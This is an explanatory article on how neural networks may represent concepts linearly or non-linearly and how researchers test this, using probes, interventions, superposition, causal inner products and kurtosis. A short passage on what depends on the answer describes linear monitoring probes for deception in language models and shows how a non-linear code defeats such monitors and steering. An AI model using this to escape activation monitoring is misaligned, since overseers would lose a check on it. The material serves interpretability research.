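# Linear and non-linear representation of concepts in neural networks, and how to test between them

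## Three hypotheses about how networks store concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but it is much harder to tell which of them, or which combination, carries a particular piece of information, such as that the photograph shows a lion or that the passage mentions a Tuesday. This is a basic question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by studying their internal computations, and researchers still disagree about the answer.

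*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) names three hypotheses about how networks store concepts. Under the privileged bases hypothesis, concepts are stored in single numbers. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is spread over many numbers, but a weighted sum of them recovers it. The non-linear representation hypothesis also allows for arrangements from which no weighted sum can recover the concept.

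### Neurons, activation vectors and directions

Each position in a layer's list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation for the current input. The full list is an activation vector. If a layer has 500 neurons, each input gives a point in a 500-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. In a typical layer, every neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

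Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one activation vector per token at every layer. Their layers do not replace this vector but add to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

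Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. Each Attn term is the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and each MLP term is the output of a block of ordinary neurons (a multi-layer perceptron). The running sum is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

A concept is a property of the input that a researcher names, such as the weekday mentioned in a sentence. A feature is a variable that the network represents. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, but a network may have features that nobody has named and may lack a feature for a concept that a researcher cares about.

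A direction is a line through activation space along which a feature's value may vary. A weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights, gives the value. This sum is the dot product of the activation vector with a vector pointing along the line. A neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Some features need more than one number, so they use several directions, which span a linear subspace, a flat region through the origin.

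### Reading a concept and swapping it

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's activation vectors, without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b). For each possible answer, it adds a constant to a weighted sum of the activations h, then it converts the results into probabilities. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error then fell at almost every block, reaching 31% at the last one.

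This improvement with depth comes from a change in the form of the information, because a layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer that feeds it. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person would need the picture to see the lion in time to run. Whether a representation is linear is likewise a question about how easily information can be extracted from it.

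A probe may find information that the network never uses. Researchers test for use with a swap intervention. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replace the part of the base's activation vector that supposedly holds the concept with the same part of the source's vector. Then they run the remaining layers. If that part does hold the concept, the output should change as though only that concept in the base input had changed to the source's value.

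### The three definitions

Sutter and colleagues define three hypotheses, given here nearly word for word. The privileged bases hypothesis is that neurons form privileged bases in which the network encodes information. The linear representation hypothesis is that the network encodes information in linear subspaces. The non-linear representation hypothesis is that the network may encode information in arbitrary non-linear subspaces. This last definition uses "subspace" loosely, for a region that may be curved or broken up, so that only a non-linear function can map it onto straight axes. Other authors define "linear" differently, and some of these differences affect how to test the hypotheses.

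A basis is a set of coordinate axes, and it is privileged when something about the network makes those particular axes special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose we apply a random invertible linear transformation to the vectors that a language model assigns to words, and build the inverse into the weights that come next. The model behaves exactly as before, but every axis now means something else, so there was no reason to expect the individual axes to be meaningful in the first place. The same change fails across a ReLU because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation before it generally can't be undone by a rotation after it. By this reasoning, the neurons inside an MLP block have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with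 neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

### Two concepts in two neurons

A network with two neurons is enough to distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose it stores two concepts, *a* and *b*, each equal to +1 or −1. For instance, *a* could be whether a sentence is a question or a statement, and *b* whether it is about the past or the present. The table gives the two neurons' activations for each of the four possible inputs under three codes.

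| *a* | *b* | Neuron code: (*a*, *b*) | Rotated code: ((*a*−*b*)/√2, (*a*+*b*)/√2) | Product code: (*ab*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | (0, +√2) | (+1, +1) |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | (+√2, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, +1) | (−√2, 0) | (−1, +1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (0, −√2) | (+1, −1) |

In the neuron code, each neuron represents one concept. The rotated code is the same square of four points, turned by 45 degrees. Neither neuron represents a single concept any more (the first is zero whenever *a* and *b* agree), but weighted sums still recover both concepts. If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations, then *a* = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and *b* = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

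In the product code, the second neuron still holds *b*, while the first holds *ab*, which shows only whether *a* and *b* agree. Multiplying the two recovers *a*, since h₁h₂ = *ab*·*b* = *a* when *b*² is always 1. A weighted sum plus a constant cannot recover even the sign of *a*. Suppose the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + c were positive whenever *a* is +1 and negative whenever *a* is −1. The two inputs with *a* = +1 give (h₁, h₂) = (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). Their weighted parts cancel, so the two scores add up to 2c, and c must be positive. The two inputs with *a* = −1 give (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). Their scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative, which is a contradiction.

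The product code is non-linear only with respect to *a*, however. It has a dedicated neuron for the concept "*a* and *b* agree", whereas reading this concept from the neuron code requires a multiplication. As Elhage and colleagues remark, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. A network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello provides a similar example. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but could tell "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. A stone's colour is in effect the product of two signs, one for whose stone it is and one for which colour is about to move.

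### Where the hypotheses came from

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) reported early examples of single meaningful neurons in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained recurrent networks on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel. These networks read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward. One memory cell tracked the length of the line, starting high and decaying with each character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell kept track across stretches of about 230 characters, although the training procedure passed error signals back over only 100. The networks update each memory cell with its own separate multiplications, which favours such cells and makes the axes special in the sense described above.

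Striking examples of individual cells show that a neuron can represent a concept, but not that neurons usually do. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons that respond to a single concept seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Sutter and colleagues describe most of the evidence for the privileged bases hypothesis as indirect, consisting of unusually large activations that line up with individual neurons.

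The best-known precursor of the linear hypothesis is word-vector arithmetic. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that a given relation between words corresponds to a roughly constant offset between the vectors a language model has learned for them. For example, the vector for "apple" minus the vector for "apples" is about the same as "car" minus "cars". To complete an analogy of the form "a is to b as c is to …", they computed x_b − x_a + x_c and picked the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was very close to the vector for "queen". On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, their best vectors got 39.6% right, where guessing would get far less than 1%.

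That is impressive, but the regularity is less consistent than the royal example suggests. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a later set of word vectors, which scored 75% on one analogy test and less than 30% on a larger one.

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons to expect linear codes in networks generally. First, a neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly the better the match, so its output is a linear code for that match. Second, the next layer begins with weighted sums, which can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step but not a non-linearly stored one. Third, if a feature always has the same direction, what later weights learn to do with it carries over to inputs unlike those seen in training.

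They also addressed the objection that a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, while a language model presumably needs many more features than it has neurons. Their answer is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature makes features with similar directions look slightly active too. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, two of them are seldom active at once, so there is little interference.

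Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 on each of the other two features. A ReLU on the output removes the negative readings and, with a suitable threshold, the small positive ones as well.

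Superposition is a version of the linear hypothesis, since the features are still directions. It would explain polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, each neuron has to respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. In the table's rotated code, both neurons respond to both concepts, yet nothing is in superposition because there are only two concepts for two dimensions. Barez and colleagues urge similar caution about real models, citing work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They regard superposition in large language models as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

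Sutter and colleagues cite *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) for the non-linear hypothesis, though the paper's argument is about measurement. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues proposed that probing should estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation vector reduces uncertainty about the concept. Any probe gives a lower bound on that quantity, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however complicated, and have no special reason to prefer a linear one.

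Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so the vectors determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore reached the awkward conclusion that, measured this way, a network's representation can never be better than the raw text. They took this as a sign that the field needed a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

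The linear hypothesis can serve as one such definition, but it needs justification. Networks compute non-linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues see no prior reason to expect everything inside them to be linear. Elhage and colleagues grant that a network with several layers can store and retrieve information non-linearly, but their intuition is that this is generally inefficient. That intuition does not establish what a particular trained network does, and researchers have since reported curved arrangements in real language models, such as days of the week placed around a circle.

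### Each hypothesis contains the one before

The three hypotheses are closely related, and Sutter and colleagues make the relation precise with alignment maps. These are invertible functions that re-express activation vectors so that a concept sits in chosen coordinates, where a researcher can read or swap it. To test the privileged bases hypothesis, they use the identity map, which changes nothing, and look for the best set of neurons. For the linear hypothesis, they use an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space. For the non-linear hypothesis, they use a reversible neural network. In the two-neuron example, the identity map is enough for the neuron code, and rotating back by 45 degrees is enough for the rotated code. The product code needs the map that sends (h₁, h₂) to (h₁h₂, h₂).

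Now, the identity is itself a rotation, by zero degrees, and every rotation is an invertible function. A search over all rotations therefore includes everything that a search over neurons could find, and a search over all invertible functions includes both. The best fit can only stay the same or improve as the hypothesis becomes more flexible. (This holds for the best map that exists. A map that a computer has actually fitted may do worse, because the training got stuck or because the map memorised its examples.)

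A good fit by a non-linear map is therefore very weak evidence that the network's code is non-linear, because such a map can also fit a neuron code. Stronger evidence comes from showing that a simpler map fails where the more flexible one succeeds. The goal is to find the simplest hypothesis that suffices for a given concept at a given place in a given network.

Both "simplest" and "suffices" are hard to define. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues against judging a probe by its accuracy alone or its complexity alone, and researchers have never agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex probe. Swap interventions have the same problem, because Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm.

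### What depends on the answer

Many tools for monitoring and controlling language models are based on the linear hypothesis. Monitoring probes are often linear classifiers that check a model's activations as it runs for signs of, for example, deception. Steering changes activation vectors during a run to change the output, usually by adding a fixed vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to reconstruct activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction is a feature.

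As of December 2025, Lee and colleagues found 612 papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year. By their classification, a substantial fraction of these papers use the hypothesis to justify a linear method without testing the hypothesis itself. If it fails for some model, layer and feature, the results in those papers remain valid as measurements, but the case for using a linear method is weaker, and a non-linear method might have found more.

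With the product code, a linear monitor for *a* can be right on at most three of the four inputs. A fixed steering vector also fails, because changing *a* from −1 to +1 without changing *b* requires adding 2 to the first neuron when *b* is +1 but subtracting 2 when *b* is −1. A vector that adds 2 works in the first case, but in the second it moves the activations from (+1, −1) to (+3, −1), where the product h₁h₂ is −3, so *a* is even more negative than before. An SAE might well find a direction for *b* and another for agreement between *a* and *b*, but it could not have a direction whose activity tracks *a*. Someone who looked through the SAE's directions could easily conclude that the network does not represent *a*, even if every later layer depended on *a*.

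## Stating a claim that a test could refute

At least half a dozen versions of the linear representation hypothesis are in circulation, including one that no experiment could refute. If a linear probe fails to find a concept in a network, that result counts against some versions but not others.

### Addition and scaling

Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if its features correspond to directions in activation space. Feature i has a direction W_i, and when several features are active with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-author of that definition, wrote that it mixes up two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which for Olah means that they meet two conditions:

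- **Composition as addition:** the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** a stronger feature has a longer vector pointing the same way.

Olah thinks mathematical linearity matters far more than one-dimensionality. If some features need several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change, but if addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights. The addition and scaling conditions allow curved features. The days of the week could lie on a circle, provided that each day's point moves straight towards zero as the feature weakens and that changing the day changes only the angle. The scaling condition would fail if a vector's length recorded which item was present rather than how strongly it was present.

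A circle of weekdays therefore refutes the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not Olah's version. It is also consistent with Sutter and colleagues' version, since their definition allows linear subspaces of any dimension.

Olah considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity, at least approximately, but was not sure this belonged in the definition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, prove that this requirement would make the hypothesis considerably stronger. They ask how many neurons a layer needs in order to store m features as directions when at most k are active at once. If any non-linear method may read the features out, on the order of k log(m/k) neurons are enough. If only weighted sums may be used, the layer needs at least on the order of (k²/log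 k) log(m/k). With 100 features active at once, and ignoring constants, that is about twenty times as many. A network with fewer neurons could still add up its features as Elhage and colleagues describe, but no set of linear probes could read all of them accurately, so a failed probe would be evidence against linear readability but not against linear storage.

### All features, or some

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many features they cover. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which networks represent some or many of the features they use as linear directions, from a strong form, in which they represent all or the vast majority this way.

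Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since finding many linear features is little evidence that the rest are linear. Smith also doubts that all of a network's knowledge takes the form of features. A chess-playing system probably represents the board, but its knowledge of how knights move might consist of circuits that produce the right moves, with no vector that represents the rule.

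If the strong form covers all features without exception, a single counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues restate it that way and count the circular representation of weekdays among the findings against it. Smith's own wording, "the vast majority", is harder to refute because it allows exceptions, and nobody knows how to count a network's features to work out what share are exceptions.

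No experiment can refute the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, because read literally it is true as soon as one feature of one network is linear. As Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can say of any counterexample that it wasn't one of the "some". New models also keep replacing old ones, and a result about one model need not hold for another with different training data or a different architecture. Yet researchers who cite the hypothesis typically mean this version. It gives them little support, because the linearity of some features is no reason to think that the feature they are studying is linear.

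### Three forms for pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give "linear" a precise meaning for concepts that separate pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". They begin with three ideas that other researchers had used loosely:

- **Subspace:** the differences "woman" − "man", "queen" − "king" and so on all lie along one line.
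- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the value of the concept.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the value of the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They then prove that the three are connected at the last layer of a language model. There, the model has turned the text x into a vector λ(x). It also has a vector γ(y) for each possible next word y, and it gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Suppose that the subspace form holds for the γ vectors. For every pair that differs only in the concept W, here male versus female, the difference between the two vectors is then a positive multiple α of a single vector γ_W. The constant of proportionality cancels in a ratio of probabilities, so

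log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x)·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ(x)·γ_W

In the measurement form, if the next word is one of the pair, the log-odds of one word over the other are a weighted sum of the numbers in λ(x), and the weights point the same way for every pair. A probe trained on examples may learn something slightly different. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, signs of French could raise its score for maleness, whereas γ_W would not include that correlation.

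The intervention form relies on causal separability, which means that each of two concepts can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, but English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. Let λ_W be the direction in which λ(x) moves when only W changes in the text, for example from "He is the monarch of England" to "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues prove that λ_W·γ_W is positive and that λ_W·γ_Z is zero for every concept Z that is separable from W. Adding a positive multiple of λ_W to λ(x) therefore raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king".

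The vector that measures the concept, γ_W, can point in a different direction from the vector that changes it, λ_W. Training depends only on the dot products λ(x)·γ(y). These stay the same if we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by A^(−T), the inverse of A's transpose, so training does not determine the angles between concept vectors.

Park and colleagues therefore choose a different inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. They define a causal inner product as one that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, it turns γ_W into λ_W, so the same vector can be used for both measurement and intervention.

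Whitening estimates this inner product by recentring the vocabulary's γ vectors and rescaling the space until the vectors spread equally in every direction. The justification assumes that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

Researchers found shared directions in LLaMA-2 for various concepts. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, these included gender, plurals and country–capital pairs, but not the relation between a thing and its parts.

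### Perpendicular by chance

The theorems apply only at the last layer, because that is the only layer where dot products with the γ vectors give the output directly. Most of the experimental evidence for linear features comes from earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, in which linear probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. They add that known non-linear representations have appeared most often at the last layer, the only layer where the theory predicts linear structure. Nobody has explained this mismatch between the theory and the experiments.

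The reliance on word pairs is a further restriction. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that a concept like truthfulness has no pair of single tokens to define it, and that one pair may stand for several concepts at once. ("King" and "queen" differ in rank as well as in gender.)

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. They also derived a prediction about hierarchies. For example, after whitening, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Their measurements on the model Gemma-2B agreed with this prediction.

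Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the code from an early version of that paper on words that should not have shown the pattern. One set was emotions, and another was five meaningless categories of unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories came out about as perpendicular as the animals had, and so did joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions.

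The most basic explanation for vectors being nearly perpendicular is the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02, and almost any two unrelated vectors will be nearly perpendicular.

Whitening can also produce the predicted geometry without a real hierarchy, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi, 2024) argues with a toy vocabulary of six words. Suppose whitening has made the six word vectors exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. If any three of the words form an invented category whose vector is the average of theirs, that vector's dot product with each member and with itself is 1/3. It is therefore perpendicular to the difference between any member and the category,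 just as the theory predicts for real hierarchies. (The paper adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, but this relation fails for the sum and holds for the average.) A real vocabulary has more words than dimensions, so the effect there is only approximate. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi also found the same geometry when they replaced the model's word vectors with random, untrained ones.

One of the criticised paper's authors answered in the comments under Golechha and Nandi's post, agreeing that the original experiments had too few baselines and reporting three new ones:

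- **Random parents:** with a random vector in place of the one for "animal", the cosines were no longer near zero.
- **Shuffled words:** with the word vectors dealt out to the wrong words, the perpendicular pattern remained. Each small category still lay inside a larger one, and this was enough to produce it.
- **Shuffled words and split data:** estimating the vectors from separate parts of the data removed the effect of one category's lying inside another. The shuffled words then lost the pattern, but the real ones kept it.

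The random-parent result proves little. If m is the vector for "mammal" and r is a random vector, then m·r is close to zero, so (m − r)·r is close to −‖r‖², which is never zero. Lee and colleagues make this objection, but it does not apply to the split-data comparison, which is good evidence that the hierarchy result depends on what the words mean.

The earlier claim about separable concepts has weaker support. Golechha and Nandi relay a further reply that joy and sadness are causally separable because some contexts make both words more likely, so the theory does not predict opposite directions for them. If so, the near-zero cosine between their directions is as consistent with chance as with the theory.

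The more recent *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses two shuffling controls, one that shuffles vectors across the whole vocabulary and a finer one that shuffles them only within a small tree of related concepts. The within-tree shuffle keeps every similarity between the tree's vectors and changes only which vector belongs to which concept. A pattern that remains after this shuffle can't depend on where each concept sits in the hierarchy.

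### Model, layer, feature, dataset

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many specific ones. Each concerns one feature at one location l in a model M, over a distribution D of inputs. They specify the feature by the set of values it can take, a function y_f that gives its correct value for each input, a loss ℓ_f that scores errors, and a tolerance ε ≥ 0. The vector emb(x) is the activation at l on input x. Their definition has two parts.

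**Formation.** The feature is linearly represented at l in M over D if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

E_{x∼D} [ ℓ_f( W emb(x) + b, y_f(x) ) ] ≤ ε

A claim that the model uses such a representation specifies an intervention I_f on the activation vectors at l. The model causally uses the representation over D if replacing emb(x) with I_f(emb(x)) produces the corresponding counterfactual change in its output.

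Formation is about whether a linear function can read out the feature. For a simple classifier, if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is the error rate of a linear probe. Setting ε to 0.05 then requires 95% accuracy.

The product code from the two-neuron example shows that whether a claim is true can depend on D. The code stores *ab* and *b*, and no linear rule gets *a* right on more than three of the four inputs. If all four are equally common, the error rate is at least 25%, so the claim that the code represents *a* linearly is false for any ε below 25%. Now let *a* = +1 mean a question and *b* = +1 the past tense, and take the inputs from a history book that contains no statements in the present tense. The sign of h₁ − h₂ + 1 gives *a* correctly on all of these inputs, so the claim is now true of the same network.

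The accuracy of GloVe word vectors, for example, fell sharply on the larger analogy test. The claim that GloVe stores analogies linearly is therefore neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone names the test set and the accuracy needed to pass.

The choice of feature matters just as much. Lee and colleagues note that one paper uses "gender" to mean the difference between "king" and "queen", while another uses it to mean a bias that shows up in sentences about a nurse. With the Othello network, changing the feature from a stone's colour to its owner turned an apparent failure into a success.

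Merullo and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on when linear structure appears, going by Lee and colleagues' account. They studied facts with a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital, in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. For each type of fact, they asked whether a single linear map could turn the subject's vector at a middle layer into the object's vector at the last layer:

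h_object = W h_subject + b

Such a map tended to exist when the subject and object often occurred together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, but not when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation, and whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure is still an open question.

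The tolerance also distinguishes this approach from ordinary significance tests. Some researchers have tested whether a linear fit does better than it would with randomly reassigned labels. On a large enough dataset, a probe that is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question will easily pass such a test, even though its error rate would exceed any tolerance that a designer of monitoring probes would accept.

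The definition still has two gaps. First, the expected loss must cover fresh inputs from D, not just the examples used to train the probe. In 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can reproduce any yes-or-no labelling of 2,049 points in general position, so every feature would count as linear on a small fixed dataset. Second, ε applies only to formation, so a claim about use needs its own standard of success, such as the share of interventions that must produce the predicted output.

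A network can form a linear representation of a concept without using it. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a toy network with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed because it only has to add up the neurons for red objects, so the network represents red linearly by Lee and colleagues' definition. But according to the post, the network has no "red" feature. Possibly no later step treats red objects alike, and only an intervention could show whether one does.

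### Probes and displacements

A claim about formation involves a probe, while a claim about use often involves a displacement, a vector that researchers add to the activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that probes and displacements are different kinds of object, because they change in different ways when we describe the same network in new coordinates. Both are lists of d numbers, and people often treat them as interchangeable.

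If the new activation vector is h′ = Ah for an invertible matrix A, a displacement v becomes Av. A probe w must become w′ = A^(−T)w to give the same readings, so that w′·h′ = w·h.

Take the two-neuron network that stores *a* in h₁ and *b* in h₂, and let A have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The table gives each object in both descriptions.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (h₁, h₂) | (h₁, h₁ + h₂) |
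| Displacement that raises *a* by 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Probe for *a* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Probe for *b* | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

In the original coordinates, the displacement and the probe for *a* are the same list of numbers. In the new coordinates, the cosine between them is 0.71. If the second row of A were (10, 1), the cosine would be 0.10, but the network would still behave identically as long as its next layer undid the change of coordinates.

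The difference matters for steering. Adding the displacement (1, 1) in the new coordinates raises the reading for *a* by 1 and leaves *b* unchanged. Adding the probe's weights, (1, 0), also raises *a* by 1 but lowers *b* by 1. The probe for *a* is perfect in both descriptions, so its accuracy does not reveal this side effect.

Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that converts probes into displacements consistently under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that turns every probe into zero. An inner product gives a conversion that is consistent only under changes that preserve lengths and angles. If only the direction of the displacement matters, the conversion is also consistent under uniform rescaling. A cosine between a probe and a steering vector can therefore be meaningful if its user is willing to defend a particular way of measuring angles.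 The causal inner product is one candidate, and Yao and colleagues see the dispute over random concepts as a question about whether it is the right one.

Lee and colleagues use the shortcut themselves in an appendix to their paper, where they connect measurement with intervention at any layer by using one vector v for both. Adding αv to an activation vector raises its dot product with v by α‖v‖², but this shows only that the researcher's reading goes up, not that the network's output changes. In other coordinates, the two roles of v would need two different vectors.

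A well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues (2024) shows how easily what a claim refers to can change within one paper. They computed the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. In one experiment they added this difference to the activations, so its length affected the result. In another they removed the activations' component along it, so only its direction mattered. Both interventions worked, and the paper presents them together as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments as valid but point out that the combined conclusion is stronger than either one supports.

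Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the angles inside that network are facts about it, whatever other descriptions are possible. But they say that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion from those angles should first show that they stay the same when the network is retrained from a different random start. They say that researchers rarely do this.

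## Testing whether individual neurons have a special role

The privileged bases hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the coordinate axes are special, meaning that the same activation vectors would look different if described along other axes. The second is that single neurons carry single concepts. The first claim can be true without the second. If one coordinate of the residual stream had the value 20 for every token, its axis would stand out from the others, but its value would carry no information about the input. Real language models have coordinates that come close to this.

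### Where the axes can be special

By the symmetry argument in the first section, the neurons inside an MLP block have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. The algebra for the stream is short. Leaving out normalisation, each MLP block reads the stream h through one matrix and writes to it through another:

h ← h + W_out f(W_in h)

Suppose we replace h with Rh, W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with R W_out, where R is a rotation. Since RᵀR is the identity, the input to f doesn't change, and the block's output is rotated by R. If we adjust every other matrix that reads from or writes to the stream in the same way, the model's predictions stay the same.

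A ReLU breaks the symmetry. For example, it turns the inputs (1, −1) to a pair of neurons into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The only invertible linear changes that have the same effect before or after a ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number, and these map every neuron's axis onto a neuron's axis.

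Queries and keys in attention modules allow even more freedom in the choice of basis than the residual stream does. Attention modules compute how much one token draws on another from the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. We can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ^(−T) without changing any dot product, just as a probe's readings stay the same when we transform it along with the activations. For example, if we multiply the first coordinate of every key by ten and divide that of every query by ten, the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98, but the model behaves exactly as before.

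We therefore can't infer anything about the function a model computes from the angles between its keys. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Many models rotate queries and keys to mark each token's position, which restricts the choice of Λ, but Yao and colleagues show that the angles still have no fixed meaning.

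These arguments concern only the architecture. Training might still favour particular axes in the residual stream, and we have to measure a trained network to find out.

### The kurtosis test

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed a test based on kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a variable X with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

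kurtosis = E[(X − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

A Gaussian (the bell curve) has a kurtosis of 3, and rare, extreme values push it higher. The test has four steps:

1. Take the activation vector for one token and treat its d coordinates as d draws from a single distribution.
2. Compute the kurtosis of these d numbers.
3. Average the result over many tokens and compare it with 3.
4. As a control, apply one random rotation to all the vectors and repeat. The answer should now be 3.

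The number 3 is the kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution. If the basis is not privileged, each feature should have a random direction, and one can produce such a direction by drawing every coordinate from a Gaussian and rescaling the result. An activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so its coordinates should be roughly Gaussian too.

Now suppose that each feature has its own axis. Let the features be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with total probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The mean is 0, and X² and X⁴ both average 0.1, so the kurtosis is 0.1/0.1² = 10. If a coordinate instead holds an equal mix of n such features, the fourth moment of their sum is 0.1n + 3n(n − 1)(0.1)², and the variance is 0.1n. Therefore

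kurtosis = [0.1n + 0.03n(n − 1)] / (0.1n)² = 3 + 7/n

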